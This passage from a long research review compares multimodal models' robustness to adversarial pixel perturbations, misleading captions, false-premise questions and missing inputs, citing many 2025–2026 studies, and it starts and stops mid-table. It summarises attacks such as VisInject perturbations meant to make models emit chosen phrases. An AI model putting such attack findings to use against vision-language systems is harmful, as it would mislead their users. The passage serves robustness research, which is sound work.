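| TextVQA | 65% | 66% | 22% | 26% |
| VizWiz | 88% | 89% | 23% | 18% |
| VQAv2 | 82% | 83% | 38% | 45% |

Under the weak attack, the 13B model scored higher on all six tests, but it also started higher. It kept a clearly larger share of its original score only on COCO. Under the strong attack, it kept a larger share on three tests and a smaller share on the other three. Two of those three advantages, on OK-VQA and TextVQA, are doubtful. On these tests, the more advanced attack did less damage to the 13B model than the simpler 100-step attack did, which suggests that the advanced attack didn't work properly.

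In an appendix, Bhagwatkar and colleagues write that a larger backbone helps only against the weak attack. They base this on tests at ε = 4/255 and 16/255, but the tables for both contain obvious errors. At 4/255, the 13B model's scores under the weak attack are identical to its scores under no attack, and its scores under the strong attacks match the 7B model's in all but one cell. At 16/255, its strong-attack scores are the same as the 7B model's, except that the entries for two tests are swapped between the two attacks. Only the results at 8/255 are usable for this comparison, and they show little benefit from nearly doubling the backbone's size, even against the weak attack.

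The researchers suggest that the perturbation corrupts the encoder's output before it reaches the backbone, so a larger backbone just has more capacity to interpret bad information. Their other experiments fit this explanation. They kept Vicuna 7B as the backbone and tried four ordinary encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 (an encoder trained on images without captions). Under the strong attack, all four versions scored between 2 and 7 on COCO, compared with more than 100 on clean images. The encoders differ in training data and objective, and SigLIP is somewhat larger, but none of these differences protected the model.

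Adding a second encoder didn't reliably help either. In one version, DINOv2 received a perturbed image and CLIP received a clean copy, but the COCO score still fell from 113.8 to 6.0. With SigLIP in place of CLIP, it fell from 125.9 to 25.2.

### Encoders trained on perturbed images

If the encoder is the weak point, a better encoder should help more than a larger backbone. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested this by giving LLaVA-1.5-7B several encoders that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images with perturbations computed to fool the model. The table shows average caption scores on COCO and Flickr30k. The strongest attack combines several attempts on each image, again with ε = 8/255. Encoders marked H have about twice as many parameters as those marked L.

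| Encoder | Training | Clean images | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, L | Ordinary | 100.3 | 1.1 |
| FARE, L | CLIP, then perturbed ImageNet pictures | 87.6 | 13.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP, L | Perturbed web images with captions | 96.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP, H | Perturbed web images with captions | 100.0 | 44.2 |
| AdvXL, H | As above, then perturbed ImageNet pictures | 82.9 | 32.9 |

The first three encoders have the same design and size, so the rise from 1.1 to 41.6 comes from training. Doubling the encoder's size added less than 3 points. Most of that gain reflects the H version's higher clean score, since the L version kept 43% of its clean score and the H version 44%. On the question-answering tests, average accuracy under the strongest attack was zero with ordinary CLIP and 25.9% with the robust L encoder.

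Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on images together with captions is the decisive factor. An encoder trained only on perturbed ImageNet pictures scored 7.3 under the strongest attack. But that encoder is also smaller than the others and learned from far fewer images, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of captions from that of the amount of data. FARE is at a further disadvantage because its training keeps its output close to the original CLIP's, so that it can replace CLIP in an existing model. The two H encoders are easier to compare. Adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet after the web training lowered the full model's score under attack from 44.2 to 32.9, so the extra training made it less robust.

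Malik and colleagues also applied adversarial training to the full model, by default updating the connector and the backbone but not the encoder. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, the caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under the strongest attack were zero. With the robust L encoder, the same training raised the caption score under that attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%, with a small loss on clean images. The researchers therefore call a robust encoder a prerequisite for this kind of training. Also updating the robust encoder lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, which suggests that its original training is worth preserving.

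The robust encoder also helped in OpenFlamingo-7B, where it resisted the strongest attack better than CLIP or FARE did. OpenFlamingo-7B has a different language model and passes image information to it through cross-attention, so the encoder's advantage doesn't depend on one way of connecting it to the language model.

An encoder that resists pixel perturbations may still be easy to mislead in other ways. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, compared 22 models, including ordinary CLIP, six robust versions of it (FARE and a similar method, TeCoA), SigLIP2 and BLIP-2. They used images that nobody had altered pixel by pixel:

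- photographs with misleading words in them, some real and some with the words added digitally
- ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unmodified photographs that people recognise about 90% of the time but that standard classifiers get wrong
- generated pictures of animals in odd scenes, such as green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day

The robust CLIP encoders classified images less accurately than ordinary CLIP on both ImageNet-A, where they averaged 34.2%, and RTA-100's real photographs with misleading words, where they averaged 31.6%. Training against computed noise had made them worse at handling misleading words. Jia and colleagues didn't test the AdvXLCLIP encoders, which learned from many more images, so it is unclear whether these have the same weakness.

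SigLIP2 did best in almost every test. The researchers suggest this is because its training data was more varied, but SigLIP2 also has a different training objective from CLIP, and its versions differ in size. The question-answering comparison is even less controlled. The CLIP encoders were used in an older system that read the question with a small recurrent network, while SigLIP2 was used in PaliGemma 2, which includes the Gemma 2 language model. BLIP-2 used its own backbones. A higher score for SigLIP2 could therefore come from the language model.

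### BLIP-2 and its connector

BLIP-2's Q-Former reduces any image to 32 vectors. A connector this narrow might discard a perturbation along with other fine detail. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, report a result that seems to support this. They added small perturbations to seven images and compared four models' answers before and after:

| Model | Answers that differed noticeably in wording | Answers that differed substantially in meaning |
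|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% |
| BLIP-2 with OPT-2.7B | 0% | 0% |

A language model judged the differences in meaning. The perturbations were meant to make the models produce particular phrases, but only 2 of 6,615 answers contained the intended phrase. The result therefore concerns whether the perturbations disturbed the models' answers, and they disturbed none of BLIP-2's 2,205 answers.

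Liu and Lao call BLIP-2 the largest of the four models and credit its connector, the Q-Former. Size is an unlikely explanation because all four models are small. But BLIP-2 also differs from the others in its encoder, backbone, training data and image resolution, so the comparison can't show that the Q-Former was responsible.

The paper lists several other possible causes. One is how the researchers made the perturbations. Only part of the process took BLIP-2 into account, and a separate network, never tuned for models with a Q-Former, produced the final pixel changes. Liu and Lao consider this the most likely cause when they discuss the result in detail, although they credit the connector elsewhere in the paper. The other models may also have dominated the calculation, so that the perturbations mainly targeted them.

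A model can appear resistant because the perturbation doesn't suit the exact test. Bhagwatkar and colleagues computed a strong perturbation for LLaVA-7B with one prompt, which lowered its COCO score to 12.5. When they put a random string before the prompt, the model scored 94.6 on the same perturbed images. Changing the prompt is not a general defence, however, as Malik and colleagues found that it gave only marginal gains against a stronger attack. GPT-4o also withstood one of Liu and Lao's perturbed images, in a single informal trial.

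Resolution is another rival explanation. BLIP-2 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the software shrank each picture from 448 by 448 by averaging every four pixels into one, which smooths out fine changes. Simple changes to an image can have a large effect. When Malik and colleagues added random noise to perturbed pictures, LLaVA with ordinary CLIP recovered from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, without any change of connector. They note that the noise wouldn't stop an attacker who could fully adapt to it, but Liu and Lao didn't adapt their perturbations to BLIP-2's shrinking in the final step.

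BLIP-2's ability to follow instructions may matter too. Liu and Lao's questions include requests such as extracting all the text from a screenshot, but the version of BLIP-2 they tested uses OPT, a language model without instruction tuning. If it responds to such requests with a short stock answer, that answer could stay the same however the image changes. Liu and Lao don't list this as a cause. An easy check would be to swap in a completely different image and see whether BLIP-2's answer changes.

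Other evidence counts against a general protective effect of the Q-Former. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite earlier research that found BLIP-2 vulnerable to pixel perturbations. In question-answering tests by Jia and colleagues, versions of BLIP-2 with FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned language model, resisted misleading words and odd generated scenes better than versions with OPT. Both kinds have a Q-Former, so it can't explain the difference. The language model probably does, although one OPT version also received example questions in its prompt and the other versions didn't.

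Jia and colleagues also found that words in the image hardly affected BLIP-2 when it outlined objects. For that task they attached a small decoder directly to BLIP-2's vision encoder, so the encoder alone may account for this resistance. The resistance was of limited use because BLIP-2 outlined objects poorly in general.

A controlled test would compare a Q-Former with a projection in otherwise identical models, with perturbations computed separately for each. Liu and Lao propose a simpler test, which they didn't run, of showing BLIP-2 the original attack image without the second step. If its answers changed, the second step would be the likely reason for its apparent immunity. However, this test wouldn't separate the effect of the Q-Former from that of the lower resolution.

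### Models that lose an input

The best attempt to separate architecture from size comes from medicine, where sensors often fail. *MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) trained six models to classify data such as heart recordings, brain signals and hospital records from nine datasets. It removed 20% or 50% of the input in both training and testing, either by dropping whole channels or by cutting gaps into them. None of the inputs was false, and the models are specialised classifiers, most of them far smaller than the multimodal models in the other studies.

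The benchmark sorts the models into three families. Channel-independent models process each signal separately before combining them. The shared-specific model separates information the signals share from information specific to each. The rest are mixture-of-experts models. The benchmark scores the models by AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

| Model | Family | Parameters | Complete input | Missing input | Loss |
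|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maestro | Mixture of experts | 1.0 million | 0.856 | 0.825 | 0.031 |
| Flex-MoE | Mixture of experts | 1.5 million | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.028 |
| ShaSpec | Shared-specific | 2.3 million | 0.799 | 0.787 | 0.012 |
| CLIMB | Channel-independent | 9.5 million | 0.818 | 0.796 | 0.022 |
| MIRA | Channel-independent | 30.0 million | 0.798 | 0.776 | 0.022 |
| FuseMoE | Mixture of experts | 67.6–805.7 million | 0.777 | 0.729 | 0.049 |

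Zheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.03 between size and robustness, which would mean larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. They describe this as an analysis of 657 observations, but the value matches a ranking of the six models in the table by size and by loss of score, and the reported p-value of 0.96 also fits six data points. With so few models, the analysis could miss even a fairly strong relationship. When the researchers ranked the models by remaining score instead, the correlation with size was −0.60, so the larger models tended to do worse.

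They also measured how much of the variation in results each factor explains, after accounting for the dataset and the kind of missing data. Adding the architecture family to a statistical model that already included size raised the explained share by 7.0 percentage points, compared with 3.2 points for adding size to one that already included the family. Size added nothing when they excluded FuseMoE, the largest model and the one that lost most.

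When whole channels were missing, the mixture-of-experts family had the largest loss in 16 of 18 comparisons. But the three families contain only three, two and one models, so these results are weak evidence about any design in general. The grouping is also debatable, because the benchmark classifies MIRA as channel-independent even though it also contains a mixture of experts.

To control for size more directly, Zheng and colleagues retrained one model from each family on two datasets, with between 7.5 and 12.5 million parameters. With half the input missing, the average scores were 0.803 for ShaSpec, 0.737 for CLIMB and 0.699 for Flex-MoE. The models ranked in the same order with complete input, so these scores are not strong evidence for ShaSpec's shared-specific design. Flex-MoE's score dropped the least when input was missing, by an average of about 0.02, compared with 0.04 for ShaSpec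 and 0.05 for CLIMB.

On heart recordings, Flex-MoE lost the most accuracy and ShaSpec the least. On wrist-sensor data, Flex-MoE lost none, though it started with the lowest score. So at equal size, the design clearly affected accuracy, but its effect on how much accuracy the models lost depended on the data.

*Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of combining the same text and image encoders. Concatenation places the two outputs side by side, gating learns how much weight to give each, and cross-attention lets the representation of one input draw on that of the other. The paper made this comparison with two pairs of encoders and also tested CLIP-style models and BLIP-2. All the models trained on text and images together and were then tested with every image removed.

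Across 27 combinations of model and dataset, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 100) fell by an average of 4.74 points. Cross-attention models tended to lose more than designs that combine the inputs less closely. The largest fall, 20.29 points, was for a cross-attention model on SNLI-VE, a test of whether a picture supports a statement.

Losing an input removes some information, so Sui and colleagues also trained versions of each model on text alone. In 26 of the 27 combinations, the model with both inputs did best, the text-only model came second, and the model trained on both but tested without the image came last. The last two had the same information at test time, so the model trained on both must have learned to depend on the image in a way that made it worse at using text alone.

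The researchers traced this dependence by comparing the weights of the two models, layer by layer. For each layer, they found the k input directions to which it responds most strongly, and computed the average angle between the two sets:

average angle = (1/k) · Σ arccos(σᵢ)

The numbers σᵢ measure how closely the two sets of directions overlap. If both layers respond to the same directions, every σᵢ is 1 and the average angle is zero. In the cross-attention model on SNLI-VE, the angle was about 16 degrees in a layer where text and image interact, but no more than 2 degrees in the final classifier. Across all 27 combinations, those with larger angles in the interaction layers tended to have larger losses (a correlation of 0.91 after adjusting for differences between model families).

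Training removed much of the weakness without changing the architecture. When the researchers trained the cross-attention model on SNLI-VE both with and without images, its text-only score rose by 13.57 points, and its score with both inputs fell by less than one. Their own method, which rotates the weights of one layer towards those of the text-only model, raised the text-only score by 8.06 points and left the score with both inputs almost unchanged. Cross-attention may make it easier for a model to become dependent on an image, but the training data strongly influenced whether it did.

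A model that performs much worse without the image may still resist false text well, since a false caption could influence it less if it relies heavily on the picture. Sui and colleagues didn't give their models contradictory inputs, so their results don't show whether cross-attention would make models more or less likely to be misled by false text.

### A separate component to weigh the inputs

In *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026) added a component that rates the inputs, which the basic design lacks. Their design follows global workspace theory, which holds that specialised systems in the brain, such as vision and language, share information through a common space of limited capacity. An attention mechanism selects what enters that space.

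In the model, each input i first becomes a vector gᵢ of the same length. The workspace then combines them into a single vector z:

z = tanh(Σ αᵢ · gᵢ)

The weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1. To set them, the selector first combines all inputs equally and turns the result into a query vector q. It turns each gᵢ into a key vector kᵢ and compares it with the query:

αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · q)

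For example, if two inputs have comparison values of 2 and 0, the first receives a weight of 0.88 and the second 0.12, so the workspace consists mostly of the first input.

The researchers trained the workspace and the classifiers on clean data and froze them. They then corrupted all but one of the inputs and trained only the selector. One dataset, Simple Shapes, describes geometric figures through pictures, text and lists of attributes. In the other, MM-IMDb, the model predicts a film's genre from its poster and plot summary.

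On Simple Shapes, the selector has 4,544 parameters, while the two comparison systems, DynMM and GMU, trained 92,578 and 113,340 parameters on the corrupted data. The selector did better at most levels of corruption that weren't used in training. It also learned to rely on a type of input that had always been corrupted during training. When that input was the only clean one, accuracy fell by less than 5%, while the other two systems did much worse.

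The selector works on top of a much larger frozen system, so these figures don't mean that a smaller model was more robust. Training also differed, since all the trainable parts of DynMM and GMU adapted to the corrupted data at once, whereas Bertin-Johannet and colleagues trained their system in stages. Some of the advantage may come from leaving the workspace and classifiers unchanged, which prevents them from adapting too closely to one kind of corruption. But the selector itself clearly contributed, because when random weights replaced it, the same workspace performed far worse with only one clean input.

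The test on film data was milder, since even the heaviest corruption lowered performance by only about 7%. The selector again gave less weight to more corrupted inputs, but the correlation was weaker than on Simple Shapes (−0.29, compared with −0.64).

The selector learned to detect signs of damage, and one input was always intact. A false passage usually has no such signs. In the example of the blue sky and the passage that calls it grey, both inputs are clean, so training on noise doesn't teach the selector which one to use.

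## Experiments that change training or instructions and keep the size fixed

When further training alone makes a model harder to mislead, the gain did not require more parameters or a new design. But the model may have learned only to ignore text, which earns a perfect score if all the text in its training data is false. So we also need to know how the trained model handles unfamiliar conflicts and correct text.

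### Questions with a false premise

Sometimes the misleading text is the question itself. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces MMMC, a dataset of such questions. In one example, the image shows a dog surfing and the model is asked what colour the ball is. A good answer points out that there is no ball. Other questions give an object the wrong attribute, such as mentioning a blue trolley when the picture has no blue one, or the wrong relationship to another object.

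The researchers had GPT-4o-mini replace one element in ordinary questions about photographs from the Visual Genome dataset with something that conflicts with the picture. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the reference answers, working from a description of the mismatch rather than the image. After human checks, the resulting dataset had 18,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples.

The table shows how often each model accepted the false premise, according to a judge from the GPT-4o series:

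| Model | Original | With an instruction to check | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 57.0% | not trained | not trained |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 57.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6% | 84.7% | 52.3% | 29.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6% | 60.0% | 32.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0% | 37.4% | 32.0% | 20.5% |

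Before training, every model accepted more than 40% of the false premises, and GPT-4o did worse than both Qwen models. The 2B Qwen model did better than the 7B one, but its answers scored lower for overall quality, and one was a repeated phrase followed by coordinates. Some of its advantage may therefore come from answers that don't address the question.

The instruction told models to check whether the image contains what the question mentions. It helped LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, made Qwen2-VL-2B much worse, and hardly affected the others. Larger models may be better at using such an instruction, but two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for this, and GPT-4o didn't benefit at all.

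### How the reinforcement learning works

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the reference answers word for word. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, and a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, judges whether it means the same as the reference. The reward r arrives at the last token:

r = +1 if the meanings match, −1 if they don't

All earlier tokens receive 0. For the surfing dog, "The ball is green" would receive −1 and "I can't see a ball" would receive +1, even if the reference uses different words. Training then makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues think this method works better than fine-tuning because the model explores a wider range of answers.

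Reinforcement learning gave the lowest rate for every model trained, although it used only 1,000 examples, compared with 10,000 for fine-tuning. Longer training made the models collapse. The two Qwen models ended up less than 4 points apart, which is within the variation between training runs, and both, including the 2B model, accepted far fewer false premises than GPT-4o on this kind of question.

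InstructBLIP's improvement isn't real resistance to misleading inputs. Its three training runs gave very different results, with a standard deviation of 18 points. During training, the model began to write long, repetitive answers, and its average quality score fell from 1.85 to 1.48 on a scale from 0 to 4.

The gains also varied by type of conflict. After reinforcement learning, LLaVA-1.5-7B still accepted 22% of false objects, 33% of false attributes and 56% of false relationships. The published percentages imply that about two thirds of the test questions concern objects, and the training set should have a similar mix because the split was random. But a shortage of examples can't fully explain the weak result on relationships, since the model improved more on attribute questions, which are slightly rarer.

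The researchers also tested the trained models on ordinary benchmarks. Scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B changed little on most of them, while InstructBLIP's fell by up to three quarters. LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved on HallusionBench, a test of hallucinations and visual illusions, which is some evidence that its training also helped with other kinds of error. None of these tests paired an image with a false passage.

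A bigger gap is that MMMC contains no questions with a true premise, so a model could earn the full reward every time by replying that the image doesn't contain the thing in question. The stable scores on ordinary benchmarks are some evidence that the models don't do this, but multiple-choice tests such as MMBench don't let a model reject the premise. The researchers made the false-premise questions from ordinary ones, so they could also have tested the models on the originals.

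### Penalising a changed answer

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained models to ignore inputs that a task doesn't need. They first tested 15 models without this training. For image classification, they added either unrelated scientific facts or a description that falsely linked a wrong option to the picture. For written questions, they added a random photograph, a blank picture or random pixels.

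Unrelated facts usually did little harm, but misleading descriptions did a lot. The table gives accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, before and after the training described below:

| Model | No added text | Misleading text | Misleading text, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 92.0% | 13.6% | 98.0% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 93.0% | 50.9% | 98.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.3% | 43.5% | 98.7% |
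| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 95.6% | 73.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 98.9% | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.3% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 93.4% | 28.5% | not trained |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 98.0% | 90.2% | not trained |
| LLaVA-NeXT-72B | 97.7% | 83.0% | not trained |
| LLaVA-NeXT-110B | 98.4% | 93.3% | not trained |

Before training, the larger models in every family resisted misleading text better, except that LLaVA-NeXT-72B did worse than the 34B version. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B did slightly better than LLaVA-NeXT-110B, which has more than 30 times as many parameters. The one change of architecture tested didn't help. With misleading text, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 70.1% when it had features from a second vision encoder and 73.0% without them.

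The pattern was less consistent when irrelevant photographs accompanied written questions. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, replacing random pixels with a photograph lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by 6 points at 7B and 2 points at 13B. In Qwen2.5-VL, it lowered the 3B model's score by 5 points and the 7B model's by either 5 or 8, depending on which of the paper's tables is right.

The training updates the connector and the language backbone but leaves the encoder unchanged. It uses image tasks, text tasks and ordinary questions about images. The model sees each image or text task in its original form and again with something misleading or irrelevant added to the input it doesn't need. Cai and colleagues also compute small changes to that input's vectors that increase the model's error, and train on those versions. The quantity that training tries to reduce has three parts:

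total loss = error on the examples + error on the computed changes + λ · consistency penalty

The consistency penalty compares the model's answer probabilities with and without the disturbance. One version of it is

penalty = Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the probability of answer a for the original input, q(a) is its probability for the disturbed input, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.9 and "grey" 0.1 for the photograph of the sky, but a false passage changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. The penalty is then about 0.55. The penalty would be zero if the passage had no effect.

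Some models needed this penalty to resist misleading text. Fine-tuning InstructBLIP-13B on ordinary image questions lowered its accuracy with misleading text from 50.9% to 8.0%, and adding disturbed examples raised it only to 9.3%. Adding the penalty as well raised it to 98.7%. LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't need the penalty, since the disturbed examples alone brought it to 98.1%. Training can therefore make the same model much easier or much harder to mislead.

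Larger models started with higher scores, but within each family the smaller model improved more, and the two ended up level or nearly level. This comparison can't rule out that size still helps, because scores close to 100% leave little room for a difference to show.

### Does the gain carry over?

Cai and colleagues also tested disturbances that the training didn't include. With unrelated screenshots beside OpenBookQA questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 50.2% before the training to 81.2% after it. Some of this gain came from practice on OpenBookQA, since accuracy with random pixels also rose, from 62.4% to 81.8%. But the screenshots also became less harmful, as accuracy with them went from 80% to 99% of accuracy with random pixels.

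The training protected LLaVA-1.5-7B less well on new kinds of images. On Food-101, a collection of food photographs that the training didn't use, the model's accuracy with misleading descriptions rose from 31.0% before training to 69.0% after. The trained model scored 92.1% without misleading text, so the descriptions still reduced its accuracy by a quarter, whereas on Mini-ImageNet they didn't reduce it at all. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy with misleading descriptions rose from 93.3% to 97.6%, and after training the descriptions didn't reduce its accuracy. The researchers tested only 7B models on these new datasets, so it is unclear whether the training carries over better in larger models.

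Earlier experiments had similar limits. Fine-tuning on photograph questions helped LLaVA-NeXT-7B much less on mathematics, and the 7B audio-visual model tuned on swapped soundtracks still did badly on questions about sound that came with false captions.

In this training, the added text was never a correct description of the image, so the penalty taught models to keep their answers whatever the text said. They could still combine text and images when a task required both. Average accuracy on three sets of image questions rose from 63.8% to 66.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 66.2% to 68.4% for the 13B version. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 49.8% to 51.2% on TextVQA, which also tests how models handle imperfect output from text-recognition software. These results make a general loss of reading ability unlikely, but they don't show whether the models would accept a correct description that contradicted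 their first answer.

### Longer reasoning before the answer

Reasoning step by step could help a model notice a conflict, or it could give the false text more opportunity to influence the answer. Cai and colleagues asked four untrained models to consider what the image shows, what the question asks and whether anything is misleading, and then to answer. Accuracy with misleading text on Mini-ImageNet fell in all four:

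- LLaVA-1.5-7B: from 43.5% to 28.9%
- LLaVA-1.5-13B: from 73.0% to 62.8%
- Qwen2.5-VL-3B: from 94.9% to 88.2%
- Qwen2.5-VL-7B: from 96.3% to 91.4%

Three of the four also lost several points without misleading text, so part of the harm came from the prompt itself.

Training a model to reason didn't solve the problem either. On Caltech-101, another set of photographs, misleading text reduced the accuracy of R1-OneVision-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 96.5% to 84.7%. The original Qwen model fell only from 99.1% to 97.2%. In its written reasoning, R1-OneVision sometimes recognised the irrelevant input but often treated it as evidence and built long false interpretations on it.

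Newer and larger models gave mixed results. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, used 499 generated images of scenes that defy common sense. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a false sentence for each, supporting what one would normally expect to see. The table shows accuracy in tests from April and May 2026:

| Model | Image alone | False text | False text, step-by-step reasoning | False text, separate image description first |
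|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 48.1% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 46.2% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 55.1% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 65.1% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 39.5% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 55.5% | 68.0% |

Reasoning helped three models and hurt the other three. A strongly worded instruction to trust the image worked better than reasoning for all six, with scores between 50.5% and 80.8%.

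Five models scored higher with false text than with the image alone, probably because the prompt with text already included an instruction to prioritize the image and the image-only prompt didn't. The image-only scores in the first column are therefore a poor baseline.

Qwen3-VL Thinking and Qwen3-VL Instruct share the same base and have 235 billion parameters each, but Thinking received additional training for long reasoning. It repeated the false claim in 54% of cases, compared with 14% for Instruct. The difference can't come from size but may come from the reasoning training, although a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may also have put Thinking at a disadvantage.

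In the last column, the model first describes the image without seeing the text, and a second call compares the description with the text. This improved five of the six models. Much of the gain came from having two steps, since GPT-5.1 reached 63.7% even when it saw the text in both steps. The wording of the false text also mattered. When GPT-4o wrote new false sentences for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% without reasoning or a separate description, compared with 7.9% on the full set.

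Describing the image may work better than free reasoning because it commits the model to a reading of the image. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) found a similar effect with images that conflicted with common sense but had no misleading text. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to describe the relevant detail before answering removed many errors. In the remaining errors, the model's reasoning invented details to fit its expectation, such as describing a floating chair as standing on its legs. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), which tested 22 models on a range of tasks, reports that models reflect on the image less as their reasoning continues.

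### When the text is correct

When the text is correct, a model that has only learned to rely less on text should lose some accuracy, while one that has learned to identify the more reliable input should not.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, provide figures for how much a distrustful model could lose. They rewrote the false passages in MC² so that each image also had a correct one. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 85.4% of questions correctly from the image alone, 94.5% with the correct passage and 47.3% with the false one. Ignoring all text would therefore cost it about 9 points when the text is right and save it 38 when the text is wrong. If p is the share of texts that are false, ignoring text raises overall accuracy only when

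p > 9 / (9 + 38) ≈ 19%

For the other three models they tested, the threshold is between 14% and 18%. If 10% of texts are false, any of the four models would do better keeping its original weakness than ignoring all text.

Correct text helps more when the image is hard to read. On documents, the fine-tuning by Deng and colleagues raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy by 33 points when the text was false but lowered it by 15 points when the text was true. By the same calculation, that training improves overall accuracy only if at least about a third of the texts are false. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B was a better example of learning to judge which text to trust, because it followed false passages less often and true ones slightly more often, though the gain was modest.

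Lai and Huang also tested correct sentences, which lowered accuracy for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL Thinking and raised it for the other three models. GPT-5.1 scored only 17.8% with correct sentences, even though it had repeated 92% of the false ones. Errors in the supposedly correct sentences may partly explain this score, since nobody had separately checked them. GPT-5.1 scored 93.0% on the smaller set of images, for which GPT-4o wrote the correct sentences.

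When the models described the image first, five of the six scored higher with false text than with correct text. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 84.2% with false text and 79.4% with correct text. This may be because the instructions for the second call told the model to prefer its own description whenever it was confident and the text disagreed. The method protected models from false text largely by limiting the influence of any text that contradicted their description.

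## What happens inside the model when inputs conflict

A model may follow a false passage instead of a picture because the picture's content never reaches the language backbone in usable form (a failure of perception), or because the backbone has that content but answers from the text anyway (a failure of arbitration). A better encoder could fix a failure of perception, but fixing a failure of arbitration requires changing how the backbone weighs its inputs, through more parameters, a different design or different training.

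### Attention, probes and interventions

To compute its attention weights, the model gives each position in the sequence three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. How strongly position i draws on position j depends on

score = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Here qᵢ is the query at position i, kⱼ is the key at position j, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The model converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and position i receives the weighted average of the values. When the model is about to name the colour of the sky, the last position can draw on both the patches of blue sky and the word "grey" in the passage. Each layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel with their own learned parameters, so one head may copy words from the prompt while another carries information from the image.

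A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states, for example to predict whether the picture shows a car or a horse. If it succeeds, the states contain that information, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does with interventions, in which they change the output of an attention head, or replace internal states with those from another run, and check whether the answer changes.

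### Models that hold both answers

*How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) tested LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, all with about 7 billion parameters. It paired pictures from five datasets with false captions, such as a car captioned "an image of a horse", and asked the models either what the image shows or what the caption says. A model that always answered from the same input would get one of the two questions wrong.

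Nearly every model lost accuracy on nearly every dataset when the picture and caption conflicted. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision did much worse on questions about the caption, because the picture misled them. On two datasets, LLaVA-1.5 did worse on questions about the picture. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had favoured the text in MC², so the input a model favours can change with the task.

On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, probes recovered both the pictured object and the captioned one with very high accuracy from all but the early layers. In the final layers, another probe distinguished matching from conflicting pairs almost perfectly. So, at least for simple objects, these models had the information to answer either question.

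Hua and colleagues also sorted the internal states into clusters, to see whether examples with the same picture or examples with the same caption ended up together. The more closely the clusters matched the input the question asked about, the more accurate the model was (a correlation of 0.94). This correlation is less informative than it sounds because the states came from the last layer, just before the model turns them into an answer, so they should already reflect that answer.

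### Router heads

Hua and colleagues looked for the attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL that affect whether it answers from the image or the caption. They took 100 conflicting image-caption pairs from Pascal VOC and asked one question about the image and one about the caption for each pair. They then multiplied each head's output at the last position of the prompt by factors from −10 to 10. Strengthening some heads always favoured the image's answer, and strengthening others always favoured the caption's. They call both kinds promotion heads. Strengthening a few other heads, which they call router heads, favoured whichever input the question asked about.

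The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy when they multiplied the output of one head of each type by 10:

| Dataset and question | Original | Router head | Image head | Caption head |
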